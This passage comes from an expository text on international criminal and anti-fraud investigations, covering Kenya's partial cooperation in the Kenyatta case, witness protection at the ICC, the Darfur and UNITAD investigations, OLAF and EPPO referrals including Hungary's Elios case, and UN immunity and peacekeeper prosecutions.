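The Kenyan case was the first in which the judges ruled on such an application about records. Earlier findings concerned states that had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The ICC had charged Uhuru Kenyatta, a leading Kenyan politician, with crimes against humanity in the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election. In April 2012 the Prosecutor asked Kenya for financial and other records about him. A year later Kenyatta became president and so led the government that was supposed to supply the evidence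 against him.

The Prosecutor complained to the judges in November 2013. In March 2014 they found a substantial and unexplained delay by Kenya, but gave it another chance. They postponed the trial to October and told the Prosecutor to send a revised request. This request, dated 8 April, covered eight categories of records, most of them for June 2007 to December 2010 and the vehicle records for November 2007 to April 2008. Kenya disputed parts of it, but in July the judges ruled that the request was specific, relevant and necessary. The table shows where each category stood when the judges decided the Prosecutor's complaint in December 2014.

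| Records sought | What Kenya supplied | The judges' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trusts in which he had an interest | Nothing; the registry wanted a company name or number | Not simply a lack of capacity, but the Prosecutor had not rebutted the registry's explanation |
| Land transfers | Nothing; the ministry wanted reference numbers, title certificates and other papers | Not simply a lack of capacity; Kenya had not checked tax records as an alternative |
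| Tax returns | Summaries of his income tax, and confirmation that he was not registered for VAT | Below the standard of good faith |
| Vehicles | Records for his own vehicles, none for associated companies | Treated as complied with, apart from the companies |
| Bank statements | Three or four months out of more than three years | Below the standard of good faith |
| Foreign exchange transactions | A reply that the register showed none above $10,000 in his name | Treated as complied with, apart from the companies |
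| Telephone numbers, call data and mobile payments | Nothing; the phone companies wanted the numbers first | Below the standard of good faith |
| Intelligence files | A reply that none existed | Complied with |

The failure to supply company records mattered most, because the judges found that it had also affected five of the other requests, which covered companies connected with Kenyatta as well as Kenyatta himself. Without a list of companies, nobody could ask for records of their land, cars or bank accounts. Kenya's registry said it could not search by a person's name. The judges suggested that a physical search of roughly two million company records was at least theoretically possible. They also found an easier route: Kenyan companies had to file details of their directors' other directorships, so the papers of a single company might have led to many more.

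Kenya's Attorney General argued that the ICC was asking him to do the Prosecutor's investigating. He said Kenya could produce the related information within 72 hours if the Prosecutor provided land references, number plates and telephone numbers. But the Prosecutor had asked for the records partly to find out these details. The Prosecutor had one telephone number for Kenyatta, for example, and didn't believe that a cabinet minister had used only one.

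Such a demand for details could expose the source in a case that rested on a confidential report. If a driver had secretly given investigators a number plate, passing it on to get the vehicle's file could have identified him. The Prosecutor would have had to choose between protecting the driver and obtaining the record.

On 3 December 2014 the judges decided that Kenya had failed to comply and that its failure had affected the court's work, but they refused to make a formal finding or refer Kenya to the Assembly. The Prosecutor had admitted that the evidence was too weak for a trial and that nobody knew whether the missing records would improve it. The judges also blamed the Prosecutor for following up the 2012 request slowly and accepting Kenya's explanations too easily. The same day they refused to postpone the trial any further and gave the Prosecutor a week to withdraw the charges or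 show that the evidence had improved, according to an International Criminal Court press release (2014). The Prosecutor withdrew the charges two days later. She also said that people had intimidated and harassed potential witnesses.

The Prosecutor appealed against the refusal to refer Kenya. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the Prosecutor's appeal* (2015) reversed the decision and sent the question back to the trial judges. The appeal judges found, among other errors, that the trial judges had confused Kenya's compliance with the criminal case against Kenyatta, when a government's breach of its duties did not depend on how good the Prosecutor's other evidence was.

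On 19 September 2016 the trial judges found that Kenya had failed to comply, and referred it to the Assembly. They reasoned that the Assembly was best placed to give Kenya an incentive to cooperate (quoted in International Criminal Court, 2016). The court's registrar sent the letter of referral in February 2017, according to the court's record of the *Second decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance* (2016).

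The referral came almost four and a half years after the first request for the records, and 21 months after the case they were meant for had ended. The treaty does not specify what the Assembly should do with a referral, and the Assembly's leadership had described its role as "political and diplomatic efforts". A government with damaging files would probably have feared those efforts less than handing the files over. The Kenyan case shows that a government can outlast a prosecution while answering letters, attending hearings and supplying some of what the court has asked for. It doesn't prove that the records would have convicted anyone, and the Prosecutor's delays made the outcome worse.

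### Signs that a state is withholding help

Kenya never refused outright, which is typical of the problem investigators face. A government that wants to obstruct them can send some records and raise practical objections to sending the rest. Honest officials also send incomplete files and raise objections, so investigators need ways to tell obstruction from genuine difficulty.

Partial delivery is suspicious when it omits the information investigators need. The tax summaries covered various years from 1992 to 2012, a much longer period than the Prosecutor had asked for, but they did not reveal Kenyatta's business interests, which the Prosecutor wanted to know about. Kenya first maintained that it had sent the relevant tax records. Six months after the revised request, the judges asked directly, and the Attorney General said for the first time that the tax authority did not keep the returns.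 This surprised the judges, since a tax authority may need the originals in a later dispute. Investigators can guard against such delays by asking early whether a record exists, who holds it, and, if it was destroyed, when.

Disputes over the form of a request are harder for outsiders to judge, because a land registry may really need a plot number, for example. But when the judges asked why Kenya needed a personal tax number to search for land, the Attorney General said he had no way of knowing Kenyatta's number. The judges had found the ministry's application form online, and it suggested that the number might be that of the person requesting the search. The Prosecutor could have found the form too. A local lawyer or retired registrar could probably have explained in an afternoon how the registries worked, without learning anything about a source.

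Officials' refusal to try another route is also telling. The Prosecutor suggested looking for land sales in the records of stamp duty, a tax on such transfers. Kenya forwarded the suggestion to the land ministry, which had already said it could not help. The government apparently never asked the tax authority. The Prosecutor also wanted to know whether the phone companies had billing records. The companies explained that customers had not been legally required to register at the time, which did not answer the question. When Kenya's communications regulator said it needed a court order, the government took no meaningful steps to get one.

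Late replies prove little on their own, because governments are slow and prosecutors can be too. In this case the judges looked at what had happened during the delay. The Prosecutor sent detailed questions on 3 July 2014. Although the judges had told Kenya to keep working while they considered its objections, the Attorney General did not write to most of the relevant authorities until 6 August. The deadlines both sides had agreed, 8 and 15 August, then passed without the promised meetings with bank officials or the further information. Earlier that year, the Attorney General had told the judges that he would comply if the court had a "proper defendant", which suggested that the obstacle was not only administrative.

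Advance warning to the target does the most damage, and investigators may not notice it until the evidence is gone. In the Kenyan case, the bank statements came with Kenyatta's consent, and the vehicle records apparently relied on number plates his lawyers had provided. Kenya did not at first tell the Prosecutor where the number plates came from. The judges pointed out that a state's duty to cooperate does not depend on the defendant's consent, and that someone still had to confirm that the records were complete.

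Kenyatta already knew about the charges, so asking for his consent revealed little. In a secret investigation, asking the suspect for consent would reveal the case. Investigators should therefore find out how officials plan to obtain a record before they start, and state in the request that officials must not contact the suspect. If files start disappearing soon after a request reaches a ministry, somebody has probably leaked it. By then the suspect may be looking for the source as well as the documents.

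## Interviewing and protecting people inside the state concerned

When a government withholds its files, investigators depend more on people who saw what happened, and most of those people live where the government's police can find them. Both problems affected the case against Kenyatta. According to Irving's *Witnesses Located on the Territory of a State Party*, a thesis chapter on the ICC, some witnesses refused to testify out of fear for their safety, and others admitted taking bribes to give false evidence. Investigators have to meet a witness without revealing her to the government, and she then has to stay safe until a trial that may be years away.

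### Meeting the witness

Article 99(4) of the Rome Statute lets the Prosecutor interview a willing witness on a member state's territory without that state's officials present, if their absence is essential. But the government still learns that investigators are coming. If the alleged crimes took place on its territory and the judges have ruled that the court can take the case, the Prosecutor must first consult it as far as possible. In other cases, the Prosecutor must consult the government and it can also set reasonable conditions.

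According to the International Criminal Court's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024), the Prosecutor's office sent 519 requests for assistance in the year to September 2024, including 190 notices of staff missions. A notice doesn't have to name the witness. But if investigators spend three days in a provincial town and see only one person, anyone watching their hotel can identify her. She is safer if they also meet the mayor, two teachers and a priest, or if they meet her in another city while she is there for a wedding.

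Some states expect a formal request even for a voluntary interview. In the same report, the International Criminal Court asked its members to allow these interviews without one, and to change their laws if necessary. Two years earlier, its *Report of the Court on cooperation* (2022) noted that fewer than half of the 123 member states had passed laws to carry out their duties to cooperate. A formal request usually passes through more people than a notice, which adds to the risk for the witness. It is also slow. States took an average of 54 days to carry out the requests they completed in 2023–24.

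Investigators need to assess the danger before they approach anyone. Irving's *Witnesses Located at the Seat of the Court* points out that a witness may be at risk from the moment someone sees her talking to court staff, and Human Rights Watch argued in 2008 that protection should begin with the first contact. Investigators should ask who else knows what the witness knows, whether she can travel without permission, who might notice a phone call and what could happen to her family. Sometimes it is sensible to leave her alone and look for a former colleague abroad.

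Investigators also have to know what protection they can promise a witness. Eikel argued in *Witness Protection Measures at the International Criminal Court* that the court's rules divide responsibility for protection among its organs without defining the limits of each one's role. In 2008, for example, the appeals judges had to rule that the Prosecutor could not relocate witnesses on his own authority, because that was the job of the court's Victims and Witnesses Unit. An investigator who offers a witness relocation abroad at their first meeting may be promising something that colleagues will refuse.

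### Protecting her at home

The ICC can protect a witness in its own courtroom without help, by using a pseudonym, distorting her voice or closing the session to the public. Once she goes home, the court needs the state's help to protect her. Article 93(1)(j) obliges member states to help protect victims and witnesses when the court asks. Irving lists safe houses, extra police patrols and surveillance of witnesses' homes among the possible measures. Most witnesses stay in their own country, which costs less and disrupts their lives less than moving abroad.

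These measures can work against a militia or a local politician if the police are reliable. But if the police are part of the threat, asking them for protection endangers the witness, because they need the witness's address to guard the house.

Protecting a place instead of a person can reduce this danger, because nobody has to give the police a witness's name. In the Central African Republic, court staff helped set up civilian patrols in areas where many witnesses lived. The court has also asked a state to protect an entire zone or camp. This approach doesn't help a witness who lives far from any others.

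The court has also run emergency hotlines in several countries, including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A witness who feels threatened can call at any hour, and local partners take her somewhere safe while court staff reassess the risk. There is little public information about staffing, but Irving concludes that the court apparently provides the managers and the state provides the people who respond to calls. A witness hiding from the government may therefore be calling government employees for help.

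It is also unclear which dangers the court must protect a witness from. In June 2011, trial judges held that the court had to act only against risks arising from a person's cooperation with it. Later that month, the same judges acknowledged that nobody could reliably tell in practice whether an attack was linked to testimony. Irving argues that the court should therefore protect a witness unless the danger plainly has nothing to do with her testimony. That seems right where the government is the threat, since it can arrest her for, say, tax evasion and deny any connection with the case.

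Four Congolese prisoners who had come to The Hague to testify asked the Netherlands for protection after giving evidence, because they feared execution or a show trial at home. The Congolese government promised the court a secure prison, guards chosen jointly with the court's staff, and access for those staff to visit the men and monitor any trial. The judges presumed the government's good faith and accepted the assurances for the three men in the case before them. According to Irving, three of the prisoners still had not had a trial a year and a half after they returned. Visits let the court check how the men were treated but gave it no power to make Congolese judges hear their cases. A court that has to rely on a state's promises should at least ask for promises with deadlines that outsiders can check.

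### Withholding her name before trial

A witness also needs protection from the defendant and his supporters, who may include people in government. Under Article 68(5), the Prosecutor can withhold evidence from the defence and provide a summary instead if disclosure could gravely endanger a witness or her family. This applies only to proceedings before the trial, such as the hearing where judges decide whether the charges are strong enough to go to trial.

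A summary can still include details that reveal who the witness is. If a driver heard a general in his car order an attack, for example, the Prosecutor has to leave out the car as well as the driver's name. A summary that mentions only the order is safer, but the judges have less reason to believe it. The defence also has little to challenge, so ICC judges have tended to give less weight to witnesses whose names the defence doesn't know.

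At trial, the defence normally has to know who is testifying, so that it can check whether the driver was there and whether he has a reason to lie. Article 68(5) therefore mostly gives the Prosecutor time to find another witness to the order, or to move the driver and his family. If neither works, the Prosecutor may have to do without the driver's testimony, even if it is the only direct evidence of the order.

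### Moving her abroad

No state has a duty to take in a witness who cannot live safely at home. The International Criminal Court therefore signs relocation agreements with states that volunteer. It had 24 by September 2024, down from 25 two years earlier. That number overstates the places available, because several of these states had never received a witness. The court asked them to accept "even only one family per year". It also makes one-off arrangements with states that haven't signed an agreement.

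Witnesses who relocate usually bring dependants. In its activity report, the International Criminal Court (2025) counted 137 witnesses and victims whom it had protected or relocated by September 2025, including people from earlier years. It estimated that they had 616 dependants, based on a historical average of 4.5 each. A government that agrees to take one witness should therefore expect five or six people who need residence permits, housing and schools.

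Relocation can also expose a witness, because neighbours will notice when a family of six leaves overnight and may connect its departure with a visit by foreign investigators. The family is safer leaving early, for an ordinary reason such as a job. The court keeps secret which countries host its witnesses, because anyone hunting for them could use a public list to narrow the search. Before the Prosecutor builds a case on one insider, the court should know which country will take that person's family, since it could lose its main witness if a country refuses shortly before trial.

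### The dispute over investigating in Darfur

The ICC began its investigation of Darfur, a region of western Sudan, without entering the area, and gained access later. More than 300,000 people died in the conflict there in the early 2000s, according to *ICC sentences Sudan Janjaweed leader to 20 years in prison* (Sinico, 2025). The UN Security Council referred the situation to the court in March 2005. Sudan hadn't joined the Rome Statute, but the Council required its government to cooperate with an investigation whose suspects included government forces and their militia allies, the Janjaweed.

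Luis Moreno-Ocampo, then Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, kept his investigators out of Darfur. On 14 June 2006 he told the UN Security Council that an effective investigation there was impossible without a "functioning and sustainable system" for protecting witnesses, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's article *ICC Inquiries Jeopardised*. His staff worked abroad instead, and in his third report on Darfur to the Council he counted more than 40 missions to over 13 countries since the previous report. The court also opened a temporary field office in Chad to reach Darfuri refugees, but fighting there in April 2006 forced it to close for a time.

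The judges wanted to know whether more was possible. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on Request for Extension of Time Limit* (2006) records that on 24 July they asked for the views of Louise Arbour, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. They also asked Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge who had chaired the UN's commission of inquiry on Darfur.

Cassese argued in August that the Prosecutor was being too cautious. He said investigators could make short visits to Darfur to interview selected witnesses, and could question Sudanese officials about who had given the orders. If Sudan obstructed them, the judges could report this to the Security Council. Arbour, whose own staff were working in Darfur, argued in October that investigators could do serious work during a conflict without exposing victims to unreasonable risk. She thought a visible ICC presence would itself help protect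 people.

Moreno-Ocampo replied to Cassese on 11 September, according to the ICC's case records. He maintained that he couldn't protect witnesses in Darfur and that working elsewhere was producing evidence. In June he had told the Security Council that the investigation was making progress from outside despite serious obstacles, according to the United Nations meeting record. IWPR's *ICC Progress on Darfur Investigations* reports that Sudan was also unwilling to provide security for his investigators.

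Arbour's staff and Cassese's commission had shown that outsiders could talk to people in Darfur, but not that those people could safely become witnesses in a criminal trial. A human rights monitor can publish findings without naming anyone, whereas a prosecutor eventually has to tell the defence who the witnesses are. Arbour thought a lasting presence would protect people, but Cassese's short visits would have provided little of it.

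Later events partly support both arguments. In April 2007 the judges issued arrest warrants for Ahmad Harun, a government minister, and Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed leader also known as Ali Kushayb. The Prosecutor had gathered enough evidence for two warrants without investigating inside Darfur. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime. Refugees could describe the attacks on their villages, but many people who knew who had planned them were still in Sudan, where Cassese wanted investigators to ask questions.

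Keeping investigators out of the area did not protect everyone whom the government suspected of talking, either. In March 2009, after the judges issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, his government expelled thirteen foreign aid organisations and accused them of helping the court. The expulsions showed how it might have treated a villager who had met an ICC investigator.

### How the Abd-Al-Rahman case ended

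Sudan's army removed al-Bashir in April 2019, and the transitional government that followed began to cooperate with the court. Abd-Al-Rahman fled to the Central African Republic and surrendered in June 2020. ICC investigators could now work in Sudan, and in 2021 Moreno-Ocampo's successor, Fatou Bensouda, visited Darfur.

The trial opened in April 2022. The judges closed the submission of evidence on 25 September 2024 and heard closing statements that December. On 6 October 2025 they convicted Abd-Al-Rahman after considering 1,861 pieces of evidence and the testimony of 74 witnesses, the court's president told the UN General Assembly (International Criminal Court, 2025). The conviction covered 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed between August 2003 and April 2004, according to the American Society of International Law. On 9 December the judges sentenced him to 20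 years in prison, minus the time he had spent in detention since 9 June 2020, according to the International Criminal Court's *Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman (‘Ali Kushayb’) Sentenced to 20 Years of Imprisonment* (2025).

The verdict leaves the argument of 2006 unsettled. A case that began outside Darfur did end in a conviction, but only after Sudan's government had changed and the suspect had surrendered. The verdict came more than 18 years after the warrant, by which time some potential witnesses had presumably died and others would have found it harder to remember who stood where during an attack. Nobody can say how much better the evidence would have been if investigators had visited Darfur in 2006, or how many people would have suffered for talking to them.

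Access did not last either. A new war began in Sudan in April 2023. In April and May 2025, staff from the Prosecutor's office visited five refugee camps in Chad, where other court staff joined them because they could not safely enter Darfur, according to the International Criminal Court.

If the state concerned cannot or will not protect witnesses, investigators should start with people who have already left the country. They should record these accounts carefully enough to use many years later, because they may not be able to interview anyone else until the government changes. This avoids endangering people who are still within the government's reach, but investigators may lose their testimony, as well as evidence from graves and documents that they cannot examine in time.

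### Evidence that the host country could not have

The UN Security Council created UNITAD in September 2017, after Iraq had asked for help, to investigate crimes by the Iraqi government's enemy, the armed group Islamic State. The team's job was to collect and preserve evidence in Iraq, intended mainly for the Iraqi authorities. Its mandate didn't cover crimes by Iraqi forces or the militias that fought alongside them.

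The invitation gave UNITAD access that the ICC had lacked in Darfur. In March 2019, for example, the team and Iraqi authorities began exhuming mass graves in Kocho, a village where Islamic State had massacred members of the Yazidi religious minority in 2014. But UNITAD needed the Iraqi government's cooperation to enter prisons, excavate graves and obtain official records. The government could also end the team's work by withdrawing its support for a new mandate.

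The two sides disagreed over what Iraq should get in return. The UN does not share evidence for criminal proceedings that could end in a death sentence. Iraqi courts usually tried Islamic State suspects under a counter-terrorism law that allowed execution, and Iraq had no law for prosecuting them for genocide or crimes against humanity. UNITAD could therefore hand over analysis and some records, but the UN would not release much of the evidence for those trials without assurances that the courts would not impose the death penalty.

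Witnesses' consent was another obstacle. People had given statements to UNITAD understanding that it would respect their wishes about who could see them, and some had not agreed to share theirs with Iraqi authorities. A Yazidi survivor might trust a German court but fear that an Iraqi official would leak her name to her attacker's relatives. If UNITAD had overridden her refusal, other survivors would have had good reason not to talk to it.

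Meanwhile, the team helped prosecutors in European countries, which had no death penalty. Iraqi officials complained that a team they had invited was withholding evidence from Iraq while sharing it with foreign courts. They had some basis for this, because the Security Council had named Iraqi authorities as the main intended recipients. But the Council had also required that the proceedings be fair and consistent with international law, so it had not promised Iraq the evidence unconditionally.

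In September 2023 Iraq agreed to only one more year of UNITAD's work. Christian Ritscher, who led the team, said in early 2024 that its work was not finished, but it closed that September. The UN kept the archive in New York, and Iraq received only part of the material. The statements survived, but foreign prosecutors lost the team that had searched the archive for them and could question witnesses again.

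UNITAD's experience suggests that investigators and the host government should agree before the first interview on which courts may receive statements, what punishments those courts may impose, and who will keep the archive if the government ends the mandate. Investigators should also ask each witness about each possible recipient separately, because a witness who agrees to her statement being used in a German trial may not agree to its use in an Iraqi one. These terms protect witnesses but leave gaps in the evidence that courts see. An Iraqi judge may convict a man of belonging to Islamic State without reading the statement of the woman he enslaved. A government may also refuse to let the investigators in if it learns of the terms at the start.

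## Handing a case over for prosecution or arrest

Investigators who have gathered enough evidence still need a state to prosecute or make an arrest. When they ask for either, they usually give that state's officials far more information than a cooperation request contains. A prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges wants to see the whole case, including how it began.

### OLAF's recommendations to prosecutors

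When OLAF finishes an investigation, it writes a report and can attach recommendations. A judicial recommendation asks national prosecutors to consider criminal proceedings, or to use OLAF's findings in proceedings already under way. EU case law requires prosecutors to examine carefully what OLAF sends them, but they can still refuse to act. In *Information Sharing between OLAF and National Judicial Authorities*, Panait (2015), who ran a unit at OLAF, called the office "highly reliant" on prosecutors for results. Panait thought a recommendation influenced them mainly when the investigation behind it was good. The report can also serve as evidence in national proceedings, so a thorough one can save a prosecutor months of work.

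OLAF issued 145 judicial recommendations between 2021 and 2025 (OLAF, 2026). National authorities had decided 73 of them, bringing charges in 27 cases and dismissing 46. OLAF's indictment rate of 37% counts only these decided cases. Charges had been brought in 19% of all 145 cases, and that share could rise as the other 72 are decided. Bulgaria had brought no charges in that period, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Brings No Charges on EU Anti-Fraud Office Recommendations Since 2021* (2026), while Hungary's indictment rate was 60%. Most countries had decided only a few cases, so a single indictment could change their rate considerably.

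OLAF's report doesn't explain the 46 dismissals. Prosecutors generally drop such cases because the evidence is too weak, the conduct broke a funding rule but wasn't a crime, or the time limit for prosecution has passed. OLAF's limited powers contribute to the weak evidence. Its staff can show that a company charged twice for the same machine, but they cannot tap the director's phone or search his home for proof that he meant to cheat. Delays can use up the time limit. If a state allows five years to prosecute a false claim, and OLAF hears of it in the third year and investigates for two more, the prosecutor receives the case too late. A prosecutor who wants to protect a minister's friend can give any of these reasons, and OLAF cannot make him reconsider.

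Reluctant states explain only part of the delay. EU institutions can discipline their own staff without anyone's permission, yet they had reached decisions on only 65 of the 107 disciplinary recommendations OLAF made in the same five years.

OLAF has had more success with its financial recommendations. From 2016 to 2025 it recommended recovering €8.3 billion and withholding another €873 million, and the EU budget has so far benefited by €6.8 billion. These recommendations are slow to take effect too. On average, 55% are still in progress after five years and 32% after ten. Politis' *EU Plans New Strategy to Protect Budget From Fraud* reports a recovery rate above 96%, but that figure covers only amounts for which monitoring had finished. Recovering money is also often safer for a source than a trial. A paying agency can cancel the next instalment of a grant because the invoices are inconsistent,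 without proving anyone's intent or calling the bookkeeper who noticed to testify.

### A European prosecutor

Since June 2021, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) has investigated crimes against the EU budget and prosecuted them in national courts. In participating countries, OLAF therefore no longer has to persuade a national prosecutor to take up these cases. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU bodies fighting fraud* (2025), the EPPO works through its own prosecutors based in each country, with help from national police, tax and customs authorities. National officials still carry out most of the searches, but the EPPO now decides whether to charge someone.

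The EPPO handles only crimes committed after 20 November 2017. Denmark, Hungary and Ireland had not joined it by early 2026, though Hungary did that August, according to ABC Color's *La Fiscalía húngara reabre una investigación por corrupción que afecta al yerno* (2026). OLAF now sends few new cases to national prosecutors, and made only 11 judicial recommendations in 2025. Its indictment rate is increasingly based on older cases and on cases from countries that stayed out of the EPPO.

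Libertatea's *Bilanțul activității Parchetului European în mandatul Laurei Codruța Kovesi* reports that the new office's active investigations rose from 515 in 2021 to 3,602 at the end of 2025. But few of its cases start with a private individual or company. In 2025 the office received 4,629 reports from private parties and opened 208 cases based on such reports, while 2,107 reports from national authorities led to 1,661 cases (EPPO, 2026). Many private reports probably concern matters outside the office's remit. A customs service can also attach declarations and laboratory tests to its report, whereas an employee may have only a conversation she overheard.

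A source can write to the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) or both, and the European Court of Auditors found that the two did not exchange information well. From 2022 to 2024 OLAF transferred 162 allegations of suspected crime to the EPPO. OLAF took 68 days on average to assess each one, and half took longer than the two months its regulation allows. Preparing the crime report took another 17 days. In the slowest case the assessment alone lasted almost nine months, which would give a suspect time to destroy records.

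OLAF also dismissed 2,314 allegations and checked only 62 of them with the EPPO. The auditors couldn't establish how many of the rest had reached the prosecutors by another route, because the two offices' case systems aren't linked. Before opening a case, OLAF is supposed to ask whether the EPPO is already investigating the same facts. In four cases it asked only after investigating for about a year on average. Two uncoordinated investigations can double the visits and questions that might reveal who talked. One can also warn a suspect before the other has secured the evidence.

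The auditors recommended sending all allegations to a central repository by the end of 2028, with an efficient process for assessing them. Prosecutors would then be less likely to miss a crime that OLAF had dismissed as an irregularity. But the repository would hold the names of many more sources than either office does now, so a leak could do more damage. Staff at each office could assess most allegations sent to the other without seeing who sent them.

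The European Commission published evaluations of both offices in September 2026. According to OLAF (2026), the Commission found OLAF's legal framework broadly fit for purpose. According to Știrile ProTV's *Kovesi, la final de mandat la EPPO*, the criticisms included limited access to financial information and weak national follow-up when OLAF recommends recovering money. The Commission is assessing possible changes to both offices' regulations together and planned to set out its approach by the end of the year. OLAF has asked for a "twin-track system", in which administrative and criminal investigations run side by side, but its priorities do not include a power to compel national prosecutors.

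### The Elios street lights

Hungary's Elios case shows how a state can close a criminal case while the EU protects its own money. Elios modernised street lighting in Hungarian towns, mostly with EU funds. According to Mediafax's *Un scandal legat de fonduri europene revine în prim-plan în Ungaria*, István Tiborcz co-founded the company, helped run it from 2009 to 2014, and in 2013 married the daughter of Viktor Orbán, then prime minister. Hungarian police first investigated in 2015, after opposition parties complained, and ended the inquiry without finding a crime.

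OLAF examined 35 tenders and found signs of organised manipulation in 17. It also objected to suspected overpricing and a potential conflict of interest. Gândul's *Ginerele fostului premier al Ungariei, Viktor Orbán, vizat într-un dosar de fraudă* explains part of the alleged scheme. Towns needed technical studies to apply for EU grants, and in most cases the two consultancies that wrote these studies had links to Elios. Elios then won the contracts. OLAF recommended withdrawing €43.7 million of EU funding, according to Portfolio's *Megszólalt Tiborcz István a vádhatóság most indított eljárása után* (2026), and sent its report to the Hungarian authorities at the end of 2017.

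The authorities investigated again in 2018 and closed the case that autumn, saying there had been no crime. This doesn't necessarily contradict OLAF's conclusion. To recommend withdrawing the money, OLAF had to show that the tenders broke the rules, but it didn't decide whether anyone was criminally liable. For that, a prosecutor would have to prove that particular people had knowingly committed an offence. But Gândul reports that the second investigation lasted less than four months, which is very little time for 35 tenders. ABC Color describes the chief prosecutor at the time, Péter Polt, as loyal to Orbán.

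Orbán's government then gave up the EU money by taking the project out of its final accounts for the EU programme concerned, and Hungarian taxpayers bore the cost of more than 13 billion forints. This protected the EU budget and removed the Commission's main reason to keep asking questions. Anyone in a town hall who had risked talking to OLAF would have seen that the EU avoided a loss and nobody stood trial.

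On 3 December 2026 the Hungarian prosecution service annulled the 2018 closure. Orbán had lost the election in April, and a new chief prosecutor, Péter Fejes, had promised to review old cases. His deputy, Orestis Costopulos, said that new evidence had emerged and that the first investigators had not examined the circumstances well enough. Fakti.bg's *Hungary reopens case involving Orbán's son-in-law's company* stresses that reopening the case doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime, and there was no sign that Tiborcz had been charged.

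Tiborcz's office replied that two investigations had already found no crime. It also cited a 2013 Commission study that presented the company's lights in the town of Hódmezővásárhely as an example to follow. Portfolio pointed out that the quality of the lamps was separate from how the contracts were awarded and billed.

Hungary's membership of the EPPO is unlikely to change who handles the case, because the tenders date from 2009 to 2015 and the European prosecutors can only take on later crimes. The evidence OLAF collected therefore remains with a national prosecution service, as it did in 2018, though someone else now runs that service.

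The case also shows how hard it is to control a report after handing it over. Orbán's government refused to publish OLAF's findings, but OLAF's letters to the towns about them repeatedly became public, and journalists used them to help explain how the tenders worked. A mayor who reads a letter about his own town's tender can also learn which documents OLAF has seen, and he may remember which of his employees had them.

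### Dismissal or prosecution at the UN

The UN can dismiss or demote its own staff, or recover some of its losses from their pay. It needs clear and convincing evidence to dismiss someone, a lower standard than criminal courts apply. But an official who has taken $200,000 in bribes may keep much of the money after losing his job, and a dismissed official who has assaulted somebody is free to go home.

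To have one of its officials prosecuted, the UN often has to waive their immunity. Under a 1946 convention, UN officials are immune from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in their official capacity. This stops a minister from arresting a UN auditor for criticising his accounts, for example. Taking a bribe is not an official duty, but signing the contract that the bribe paid for may be. The Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Prosecutors may also need the UN's permission to use its files or question its staff about their work.

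Referral can work well if the suspect and the evidence are in the same country. Sanjaya Bahel, a senior procurement official at UN headquarters in New York, helped a contractor's family win UN business and received cheap Manhattan property from them. The UN waived his immunity, and an American jury convicted him in 2007. In 2011, an appeals court rejected his argument that the waiver was invalid. American prosecutors had a working court and could compel testimony from people outside the UN.

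Handing a case over is harder when, for example, a finance officer steals from a UN mission far from home. The witnesses are in the host country, whose courts may barely function. His own country may have working courts but no law that covers crimes its citizens commit abroad. In resolution 62/63 of December 2007, the General Assembly strongly urged states to consider extending their jurisdiction to serious crimes by their nationals serving as UN officials or experts on mission, at least if the host country also treats the act as a crime. It also asked the Secretary-General to tell the suspect's home state about credible allegations and ask what it was doing about them.

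The resolution doesn't oblige a state to prosecute, or even to reply. The Secretary-General reports to the General Assembly each year on these referrals, and many states have not answered his inquiries. The UN may then never learn whether a prosecutor read the file and found it too weak or whether the file is still at an embassy.

The argument for referring every credible allegation of a serious crime is strong. National prosecutors can obtain the bank records that OIOS could not get, and managers would find it harder to hide an embarrassing theft by treating it as a personnel matter. But the UN gives up control of the evidence when it refers a case. The suspect's home government may be the one that helped him get the job, or its courts may impose the death penalty. Staff who gave statements for an internal inquiry may become witnesses in a country they have never visited.

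The UN can reduce these risks by sending less at first. A two-page summary is usually enough for a state to decide whether it has jurisdiction. The UN can hold back witness statements until a prosecutor has opened a case and explained who will read them. If that never happens, the witnesses' names will at least have stayed inside the UN.

### Soldiers under their own country's law

Resolution 62/63 doesn't cover most UN peacekeepers, who serve in military units lent by their countries. The agreements between these countries and the UN give each country exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its own soldiers and primary responsibility for investigating their misconduct. OIOS can preserve evidence, and can look into the facts if the soldier's government doesn't, but a court in the host country cannot try the soldier.

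Countries that send troops would probably refuse to do so on other terms, and the UN needs their soldiers. So an army may investigate itself in a village where its own patrols provide security. A girl who has accused a sergeant may have to repeat her account to officers from his army. The UN can send the sergeant home, and since 2016 the Security Council has asked the Secretary-General to replace entire units if their government fails to act on sexual abuse allegations. These measures protect other people from the unit, but the sergeant's country still decides whether he goes to prison.

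Even a state that appears willing to investigate may not bring the case to trial. In 2014 UN staff in the Central African Republic recorded children's accounts of sexual abuse by French soldiers, who were under French rather than UN command. In July Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official in Geneva, gave the confidential notes to French diplomats because France could prosecute. He had not removed the names of the children or of the staff who had interviewed them. French prosecutors soon opened an inquiry.

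The UN suspended Kompass the following April. In December 2015 an independent panel led by Marie Deschamps, a retired Canadian judge, concluded that he had not exceeded his authority. The panel criticised UN officials for doing so little about the children's accounts and objected to the UN's use of immunity to limit what its human rights officer could tell French investigators. French judges closed the case in January 2018 without sending anyone to trial.

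Kompass's critics were right that names need protection, but French investigators could hardly have pursued the case without finding the children. The UN could have sent the allegations immediately and the names a little later, once prosecutors had agreed how to contact the families. Instead, France received all the names at the start, then struggled to question the person who knew most about the interviews.

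### Arrests for the ICC

ICC judges can issue a warrant only if they find reasonable grounds for suspicion and arrest appears necessary. The court then asks a state to arrest the person. The request must include the warrant, enough information to identify the suspect, his probable location, and any documents the state's law requires. A national judge checks that the police have the right person and have respected his rights, but cannot reconsider whether the ICC issued the warrant properly. The state then surrenders him to the court.

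Judges can keep a warrant sealed so that the suspect keeps travelling and has less reason to threaten witnesses. On 23 May 2008 they issued a sealed warrant for the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and Belgian police arrested him the next day. But the officials who make the arrest have to know about the warrant, and any of them could warn the suspect. A sealed warrant also puts no public pressure on a government that is sheltering the suspect.

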